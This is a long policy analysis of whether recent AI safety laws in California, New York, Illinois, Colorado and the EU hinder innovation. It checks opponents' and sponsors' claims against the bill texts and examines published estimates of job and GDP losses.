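# The evidence for the claim that AI safety regulation stifles innovation

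## The laws, the claims and what it takes to check them

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and the European Union have passed laws on artificial intelligence. Many AI companies and investors, and some researchers, opposed them, most often arguing that the rules would slow innovation. Positions have shifted. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly favoured government licences for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2025 the US federal government had adopted the opponents' argument and was trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

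The complaint about innovation covers several different claims about several different laws, and most of those laws have yet to apply to anyone.

### The laws

The fiercest arguments are about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computing used to train them, and American bills typically set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

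The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models above that line that also cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, write a safety protocol and get an outside audit every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, while its sponsor and critics still disagreed about who it would affect.

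Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "much narrower than its predecessor". Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires them to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report certain grave incidents to the state. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law has no shutdown requirement and that legislators removed compulsory audits before the final vote. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

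New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began as a stricter bill but ended with the same size thresholds as SB 53. CSIS lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as one of the remaining differences. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois SB 315 resembles both laws but requires the outside audits that California and New York dropped. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 and the first audits are set for 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027.

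The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Makers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy. For models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, CSIS lists four further duties: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role over the Act on 2 August 2026. That summer's revision of the law left the date unchanged, the trade site ComplexDiscovery reported.

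The other half of the Act concerns high-risk systems, which face stricter duties because of what people use them for, such as hiring. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, counts eight categories of use, with obligations that include risk management, data governance and human oversight. These obligations were also due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

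Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, used the same idea of a high-risk system. It required developers and businesses using such systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists impact assessments, notices to consumers and a right of appeal among the ways to show that care. Colorado never enforced the law, whose start date was moved from February to June 2026 before a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the risk-management and impact-assessment duties and applies from January 2027. Business groups are asking the state's attorney general to reconsider the rules he has proposed under the new law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face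 Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Congress could still preempt the state laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides them. A House draft of June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft reported in September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though a federal standard may follow.

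### Frontier safety rules and AI use rules

SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models are frontier safety rules, which make developers of frontier models test for, disclose or guard against severe harms. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties are AI use rules, which govern how people use AI in decisions such as hiring or lending, whatever the size of the model.

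An employer in Denver that ranked job applicants with a small, cheap program would have come under Colorado's 2024 law, but not under any frontier safety rule. OpenAI comes under SB 53 when it trains a large enough model, even if nobody uses that model to hire anyone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, all of them rich, whereas a use rule can cover any employer, lender, insurer, school or hospital in the state that uses software to help make its decisions. An estimate of what the average business would spend under a use rule therefore has no obvious bearing on a frontier safety rule, and vice versa.

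People in the industry have noticed the difference. Brice (2024), *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Elon Musk backed SB 1047, calling it a "tough call". Two years later, his company xAI was in federal court trying to stop Colorado's law. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, partly because it regulated the development of models instead of harmful uses, according to Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed*. In his veto, Newsom likewise called for a bill aimed at high-risk settings.

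Rules on how AI is used were the alternative to frontier safety rules in 2024, but they have since met more setbacks. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat and the EU's delay to the same worry about overregulation. Much of the evidence that opponents now cite against frontier safety rules is about these use rules, often labelled only "the EU AI Act". That evidence may still have some value, but anyone citing it has to argue that it also applies to frontier safety rules, and few do.

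### Four kinds of claim

The simplest complaint is that rules cost too much. When Polis signed Colorado's law in May 2024, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Compliance cost includes only what a company spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. The California legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. For such a company, most of the salaries of the people who write the framework are not a cost of the law.

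Others say rules slow investment and research. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told SB 1047's sponsor in a letter that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and build on. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes the letter.

Another threat is that companies will leave a regulated market or keep their products out of it. According to Brice, OpenAI warned before the September 2024 veto that California risked driving businesses out of the state. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similarly spoken of leaving Europe.

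The claim about national security usually involves competition with China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. This forecast about technical leadership supports a conclusion about security only if the United States is less safe when other people build on Chinese models, which is plausible but has to be argued separately.

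One of these claims can be true while another is false. A rule may be expensive without driving anyone out. If every start-up annoyed by a Californian law moved to Texas, California would lose a great deal, but American innovation would perhaps lose very little.

### What makes a claim checkable

A claim that a rule harms innovation can be checked if it specifies a countable outcome, a size and a date, and concerns a rule that took effect. It also needs an account of what would have happened without the rule. The four examples do poorly on these criteria.

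| Claim | Outcome | Size | Date | Did the rule take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis on Colorado's law, May 2024 | Burden of compliance | None | None | No, the state replaced it |
| Meta on SB 1047, June 2024 | "Innovation", undefined | None | None | No, Newsom vetoed it |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, 2024 | Businesses leaving California | None | None | No, Newsom vetoed it |
| Stoica on SB 1047, August 2024 | Lead in open-source models | Foreign models ahead of American ones | Within a year | No, Newsom vetoed it |

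None of this shows that the claims are false. People write letters to legislators to win votes, and supporters write no more carefully. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law will "boost innovation", but gives no outcome, size or date either. Some of the material does include figures, such as the Encina study's estimates of lost American jobs and GDP.

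The shortage of rules in effect is harder to fix. Of the seven sets of duties described above, only two had applied to anyone by December 2026: SB 53, for eleven months, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has had full powers to enforce only since August. A law can change behaviour before it applies. Colorado's was law for two years without taking effect, and some companies presumably paid lawyers to prepare for it.

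Even when a rule is in force, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers have to estimate it. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in an unregulated one. In an invented example, two states, Avon and Brent, each see 200 new AI start-ups in a year. Avon then adopts a rule and Brent does not. The next year Avon has 210 new start-ups and Brent has 230. The method subtracts Brent's rise of 30 from Avon's rise of 10 and gets −20. If Avon would otherwise have grown as Brent did, the rule led to 20 fewer new start-ups there that year. Someone looking only at Avon would miss this effect because the number of new start-ups there rose.

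That condition can fail when founders move between the states. Suppose the rule's only effect was that ten founders set up in Brent instead of Avon, and that without the rule each state would have had 220 start-ups. Avon has lost ten start-ups and the two states together have lost none, but the method gives a loss of 20 because it counts each founder who moved once as a loss in Avon and again as a gain in Brent.

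A comparison between states could also understate the law's effect. Brookings expects companies to follow SB 53 nationwide instead of keeping separate safety practices for each state. Developers in other states would then be following California's rule too, so comparing them with Californian developers would show little effect even if the true effect were large. California also lacks a convincing comparison group, since 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in the state, according to Newsom's veto message. And when a rule covers only five to eight companies, one company's decision can change the result substantially. This is one reason the statistical studies tend to be about privacy laws or rules on AI use, which apply to thousands of firms.

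### Forecasts about a bill that failed

Stoica forecast what would happen if SB 1047 became law, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the forecast went untested. If American open-source models had kept their lead through 2025, Stoica could have credited the veto. If Chinese models had overtaken them, that would not have confirmed the forecast, because the bill was not in force. It would still have weakened the argument by showing that Chinese developers did not need the bill to take the lead. Chinese developers were already close when Stoica spoke, with three of the top six open-source models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking method that Stoica had helped to devise.

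The veto shelters the other side equally. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, called it "light-touch", and nobody can now test that either.

The remaining evidence is indirect. SB 53 is the obvious place to look, but its effects may not show what stricter laws would do. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, so the only laws we can measure are those that companies found easiest to accept. If SB 53 turns out to do little harm, opponents of SB 1047 can fairly reply that they were objecting to shutdown duties, compulsory audits and checks on cloud customers, none of which SB 53 contains.

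Past forecasts about laws that did take effect can also be checked. In 2024, Wiener told start-up founders that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had warned that "everyone was going to leave California", and that this did not happen. Departures can be counted, but Wiener was putting the warning in his own words, from memory, while defending a bill. A fair test would start from what the opponents wrote in 2018.

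## What frontier safety rules require and what compliance costs

Opponents of SB 1047 made many claims about what the bill contained, and anyone can check them against its text. But legislators rewrote parts of the bill in June 2024 and again in August, so a complaint that was accurate in May could be out of date by September. A fair check uses the version available to the critic at the time.

Two investors led the opposition. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter by Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually called a16z, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The bill's sponsor, Wiener (2024), answered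 both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, which called several of their claims false. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter that cites the bill section by section.

That exchange took place between the two rounds of amendments. The table compares the June text, as printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with the bill as passed, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). "Covered" models are the ones the bill regulated. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A derivative is a copy of a covered model, either unmodified or fine-tuned too little to count as a new model.

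| Provision | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing | The same |
| Fine-tuned models covered | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any cost | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Lying in a compliance statement | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalty |
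| What a developer must be able to shut down | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| When the state can seek penalties | After a violation | After harm, or when harm is imminent |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of the August changes loosened the bill. Wiener told KQED that he made them largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and the governor.

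### Start-ups

SB 1047 did not cover most start-ups, despite claims that it did. Its duties applied to developers, defined in the June text as those who train a covered model from scratch or fine-tune one using more computing than the threshold. A company that built a product on someone else's model had no duties as a developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the bill.

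a16z wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would come under the law, because the definition of a derivative had no minimum size. The definition did have none, but the duties for a derivative stayed with whoever had trained the original model. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and predicted that the number of covered models would triple within a year. It had picked the wrong threshold. That figure applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while a new model had to pass 10²⁶. No released model had done so, as Wiener had pointed out a month earlier, so the number to be tripled was zero.

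a16z had a better point about growth. At the rate it quoted, a 4.1-fold rise in training computation each year, a developer at 3 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about ten months. But the firm went on to argue that cheaper computing would sweep in many start-ups, and for new models this gets the effect backwards. A new model also had to cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would take models out of the bill. Legislators had added the dollar test by June. Before that, the bill also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, according to thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

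A16z read the fine-tuning clause correctly. The clause had no dollar minimum on 2 August, so cheaper computing could eventually have brought smaller companies under it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this objection among the misrepresentations, which seems harsh. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, and few start-ups were spending that much on fine-tuning. But the gap was real, and legislators closed it later that month with the $10 million minimum.

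Wiener also overstated his case when he told the two firms that the bill would reach "only large labs, not startups", because no clause exempted start-ups. a16z pointed out that many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million. Raising that much is different from spending it on one model, but a start-up that did spend it on one model would have had the same duties as Google. SB 53 later addressed this with a revenue threshold, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

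### Prison and lawsuits

Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" was false when it was written. The bill required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something you know to be false, so failing to foresee a misuse would not have been perjury.

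a16z made a more careful version of the argument. It conceded that perjury requires wilfulness and knowledge. Its worry was that executives would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody can measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. Lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would add to costs and make the certificates less informative. That is a reasonable forecast of how cautious companies behave, and it could come true without a single prosecution.

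The August amendments removed the criminal penalties, as Pluribus News reported. Brookings doubts that this changed much, because perjury convictions are so rare.

a16z also claimed that developers had to "prove" that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, compares this with the bill's text at the time, which required "reasonable assurance", a phrase that under the bill "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The claim was wrong, though a16z could fairly complain in August that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not mean. "Reasonable care", which replaced it, is a standard that courts have applied for centuries.

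Wiener made an error of his own about lawsuits. In his letter of 1 July, he told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But under the June text, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for a violation that had harmed nobody. Only remedies such as a shutdown order depended on harm or imminent danger. The August amendments added the limit that Wiener had described.

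### Open release

Y Combinator also wrote that the shutdown and testing duties "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Once a developer publishes a model for download, other people can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. If the law requires developers to be able to shut down those copies, they cannot lawfully publish the model.

Wiener replied that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. But the June text was muddled. It listed "a covered model" among the things to be shut down, with no condition about who controlled it, and applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives. a16z read this correctly on 2 August. Wiener's reading was also defensible, since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, and a developer does not control a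 copy on a stranger's computer. Brookings fairly calls the question ambiguous. Legislators settled it in August by adding the missing words, after which the objection no longer applied.

The Accountable AI newsletter argued for the bill in *SB 1047* but judged its original shutdown wording incompatible with open models.

A more serious difficulty was the developer's responsibility for what other people did to a model after its release. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible until somebody else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. The committee, which favoured the bill, wrote of this duty that "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about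 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour. An outsider could therefore make a safe model unsafe with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to take over responsibility for it.

The final bill required only reasonable care, but developers of open models might still have struggled to meet that standard. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have decided that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities was itself a failure to take reasonable care. The campaign for the bill said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish any covered model if they tested it and made a reasonable determination about its risks. SB 1047 would therefore probably have made open release of the very largest models riskier for their developers,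 but not impossible. Brookings adds that ordinary negligence law may already create some of that risk.

### Unclear thresholds and other drafting problems

Y Combinator suggested that courts might apply the bill to "existing software, like Google's search algorithm". That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which covered a model only if it took both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The complaint would have been fairer against the earlier version, which made developers guess whether a model would match the performance of a hypothetical one.

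The bill was less clear about what counted towards the $100 million. It valued the computing used to train the model at average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Salaries were therefore excluded, and a company that owned its chips had to count them as if it had rented them. The definition left unclear whether to include failed runs, small preliminary experiments or the computing used to generate training data. A company that spent $90 million on the final run and $20 million on experiments would have been under the threshold if only the final run counted, and over it if the experiments counted too. The words "trained using" favour the narrower reading, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on them. The ambiguity affected only rich companies whose spending was near the threshold.

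The August amendments also introduced an apparent drafting error. As passed, the bill counted a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill did not cover a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, because it was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Legislators presumably did not intend this, since people usually remove safeguards through cheap fine-tuning.

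Some objections to the bill were fair until it was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to decide whether a model was harmless enough for an exemption before they had trained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and deleted the exemption in June. The Chamber exaggerated when it said that the clause prevented companies from training frontier models altogether, because the exemption was optional. The bill also told developers at first to "implement all covered guidance", including guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. The June amendments required developers only to consider it. When some House Democrats later objected that the bill would force developers to follow NIST guidance, the bill's supporters correctly replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it would not.

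The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill would cover companies outside California. Y Combinator wrote that those companies would not face the burden. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention location, and a16z argued that courts presume a state's law does not apply outside its borders. No court had to decide the question, which is separate from whether companies would have moved.

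The bill's opponents were wrong about prison, most start-ups and proof of safety, but until August they were right about fine-tuning costs and had a case on the shutdown clause. This doesn't settle whether the bill was wise, because a critic who had read every clause correctly could still have thought the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases too expensive.

### What the laws now require

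SB 53, the law that California did pass, asks much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the duties of a large developer, which amount to the following:

1. Publish a framework that explains how the company identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. Review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons.
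2. With each new frontier model, publish a report giving its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Add a summary of the risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.
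4. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. Give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and update them monthly on any investigation.

The law requires a company to explain whether and how it manages the risks, and then to do what it has promised. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must provide a shorter release report and the incident reports, but not a framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

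New York's RAISE Act will add little for a company that already complies with California's SB 53, except that the company will have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. To meet that deadline, it will need staff who can assess an incident over a weekend. Illinois will add outside audits, which are probably the most expensive single requirement in the state laws.

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies write a framework much like California's and send the AI Office a report on each model. Reporting to a regulator can add to the cost of compliance, because the regulator can send back questions that the company must spend time answering.

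Large developers were already doing much of this. Wiener noted in his letter to the investors that the big laboratories had publicly committed to safety testing, including in voluntary commitments to the White House. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI had published a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic had published one for Claude 4 in 2025. Under SB 53, a system card with the required contents counts as the release report. For these companies, the new work is mainly reporting incidents, writing summaries for the state, running a whistleblower channel and having lawyers check every published sentence.

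A voluntary promise can also cost a company less than a legal duty because the company can drop it. Wiener gave this as a reason to legislate, since companies may change their commitments when they get new leaders or face new competitors. If a developer would have stopped testing in 2027 to save money, the law's cost includes what the developer spends on testing after that.

### The official estimates

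The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) collected state agencies' estimates of what California's frontier safety bill would cost them. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. Another agency asked for $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to compliance. These estimates were for the July 2025 draft, which included audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the attorney general. The final law dropped the audits and sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

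Setting up a new regulator costs the state more. SB 1047 originally would have created one, the Frontier Model Division, and Pluribus News reported that dropping it in August was likely to make the bill cheaper. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, examined a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and said it was "uncertain" whether companies would change their research or investment in California in response.

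These figures come from fiscal analyses, which estimate a bill's effect on the state's budget and not what companies would spend, so the lack of a company figure is no evidence that the burden is small. The staffing does give a rough sense of scale. If eight people can receive and investigate the reports of every large developer in California, each developer probably does not need hundreds of people to write them.

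### An illustration

As a hypothetical with deliberately high staffing figures, suppose a developer hires 20 people to comply with a frontier safety rule, at $400,000 a year each including overheads. The team would cost $8 million a year. For a company that only just meets the thresholds, that equals 8% of the cost of one $100 million training run a year (SB 1047's threshold) and 1.6% of $500 million in annual revenue (SB 53's).

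| | Cost per year | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 staff are new | $8 million | 8% | 1.6% |
| Half would have done the work anyway | $4 million | 4% | 0.8% |

The second row is closer to a true compliance cost. The full team would cost 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and 40% for a start-up that brings in $20 million.

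a16z warned that big companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups must pay for outside counsel, and compliance does have a large fixed cost that weighs far more on small firms. But frontier safety rules have thresholds that exclude most start-ups, so the argument has much more force against AI use rules, which often reach small companies.

### Delay, legal risk and uncertainty

Opponents can reply that the salaries of compliance staff were never their main worry. In its letter opposing SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce hardly mentioned those salaries and objected instead to "significant regulatory uncertainty" and the risk of liability for misuse that a developer could not foresee.

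Delay could easily cost more than staff. Suppose the company in the illustration has a new model that will raise its revenue by a fifth, or $100 million a year. Each month of delay costs it about $8 million in sales, as much as the compliance team costs in a year. Whether a rule causes such delays depends on its design. Under SB 53, a company can publish its report on the day of release, without anyone's approval. SB 1047 did not require a licence either, but it required a safety protocol and a working way to shut the model down before training began, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company unsure whether its model posed such a risk might well have delayed the release.

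Legal risk also differs greatly between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and then $30 million for a $100 million model. A court could also have ordered the developer to shut a model down or delete it. a16z noted that this would hurt businesses that had built products on the model and done nothing wrong. Under SB 53, the largest penalty is an eighth of the imaginary team's annual cost, and a false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

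The cost of uncertainty is the hardest of these to estimate. The Accountable AI newsletter granted that SB 1047 left some doubt about what compliance meant, because AI safety has few settled practices. Courts would have clarified the law over time, but a16z argued that the damage would come in the short term, when it thought AI development would matter most. Brookings argues instead that the bill largely spelled out what existing negligence law already expected of frontier developers, in which case it might have reduced uncertainty. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side offered data.

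Companies hold most of the data needed to measure compliance costs. To measure delay, researchers would need the dates on which each model finished training, finished testing and went on sale, for several years before and after January 2026. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the date a model goes on sale. Researchers could use legal bills and insurance premiums to measure the cost of legal risk. They could use time records to count the hours spent on compliance, if the company separated new work from what its safety staff did before.

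If developers find a rule expensive, some will probably stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, so a cluster of models below that threshold would be evidence of a real burden. However, so few companies train at that scale that the cluster might consist of two or three models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This will show how often companies have to file incident reports, but not how long each one takes to write.

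## How the American job and GDP losses were calculated

Developers have published little about what the rules cost them. Opponents have more often cited estimates of what a whole state or country would lose, and five such analyses appeared between August 2024 and November 2025. Each was made public by an organisation that represents business or advocates free markets. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so their source is no reason to dismiss them.

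The earliest study is Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), on SB 1047. It names no client, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, has it on its website. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, modelled Colorado's 2024 law for the Common Sense Institute (CSI), which describes itself as non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended CSI's work to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants Congress to preempt state AI laws.

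Longe's *The $38 Billion Mistake* estimated Florida's losses for the James Madison Institute, a think tank that also favours a single federal framework. The fifth analysis, *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, estimates the value of preemption itself.

| Analysis | Law modelled | Assumption behind the headline | Headline |
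|---|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors | California's SB 1047 | None with a number | "Substantial portions" of the AI industry close or leave |
| Young and colleagues, on developers | Colorado's SB 24-205 | 40% off the technology sector's contribution to growth | 30,359 jobs in 2030 |
| Young and colleagues, on users of AI | Colorado's SB 24-205 | Production costs 1% higher in six industries | About 40,000 jobs in 2030 |
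| Crenshaw and Richards | Colorado's law, applied nationwide | Productivity 1% lower | Up to 713,000 jobs by 2030 |
| Longe | No particular law | Businesses 1% less efficient, and workers less productive | $38 billion a year in Florida |
| CCIA | Federal preemption | Preemption produces the whole AI gain in GDP | $600 billion for the federal budget over ten years |

Only Encina examined a frontier safety rule. Colorado's law regulated the use of AI, and the state replaced it before it took effect, so CSI's forecast will go untested. The forecast also doesn't apply to the replacement, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

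### A forecast of departures without a number

Encina Advisors concluded that large parts of California's AI industry "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. It did not estimate the figures needed to calculate the loss: how many companies the bill covered, how many of them would close or leave because of it, and how many people they employed. It also did not say when the companies would close or leave. It conceded that the industry was so young that quantifying the loss "is difficult".

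Encina argued that moving to another American state "could be attractive" to AI developers because of legal uncertainty under the bill. It said start-ups could not be sure which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, and that growing computing power would bring more start-ups under the bill. Encina took both points from an interview that a16z had published in June. It also argued that larger companies "might not be able to affirm" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, because researchers had found a way in 2023 to bypass the safeguards of several well-known models.

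The $100 million figure was ambiguous, and the worry about safeguards was reasonable. But the study uses "might" and "could" in its body and "will" in its conclusion, and it gives no evidence for the change. Encina also expected companies that left California to move to other American states, which would be a loss for California but perhaps not for the country.

The study's figures describe California's existing economy. It counts 111,259 workers, who together earn $24 billion a year, in what Encina called "one AI-related industry". This is the official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also include a laboratory that tests batteries. The category had 3,496 establishments in California in 2023, when no released model had yet reached SB 1047's computing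 threshold. Encina nevertheless presented the $1.86 billion in state income tax that these workers paid as revenue California could lose.

Encina also reported that California's capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, and called this a 32% increase, when it is about 132%. The error understates the growth, so it didn't help Encina's case, but it suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic. AI companies produced only part of that revenue, as Encina acknowledged.

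### From venture capital to the whole technology sector

Young and colleagues did build an estimate, and they showed the first part of it clearly. They borrowed two percentages from a study of venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. (Their methodology section calls the GDPR an "AI regulation", which it is not.) The calculation for 2026 has four steps:

1. Colorado's economy grows by $28 billion, according to the forecast in REMI, a commercial model of regional economies.
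2. Venture capital investment in Colorado is $10,426 for every $1 million of GDP, so it grows by $292 million.
3. The AI law cuts that growth by 17%, the smaller of the two European percentages, so start-ups lose about $50 million.
4. REMI turns the lost investment into 328 fewer jobs and $61 million less GDP in 2030.

For what they called a "more likely scenario", the economists used the second percentage, a 39.6% fall in the amount raised per deal, and estimated 764 fewer jobs and $143 million less GDP. The job losses rise in exact proportion to the percentage (328 × 39.6 ÷ 17 = 764). Over this range REMI acted as a fixed multiplier, so the results depended on the percentage the economists chose.

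This part of the estimate may even be too low. The European study measured a fall in total venture capital deals, but CSI applied its 17% only to one year's growth in investment. Growth is normally a small fraction of total investment, so taking 17% off the total would have given a much bigger loss.

Young and colleagues then called the lost venture capital "just the tip of the iceberg", noted that technology makes up 20% of Colorado's GDP, and applied the 40% cut to the whole sector's contribution to growth. This step raised the estimated job losses from 764 to 30,359, about forty times as many, and the estimated GDP loss from $143 million to $5.5 billion.

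They gave no evidence that an entire sector grows 40% more slowly when start-ups raise 40% less per deal. The methodology section explains the venture capital step but not the step from there to sector growth. Established technology companies can pay for expansion out of sales and borrowing, and many of them make no systems that would have counted as high-risk under Colorado's law.

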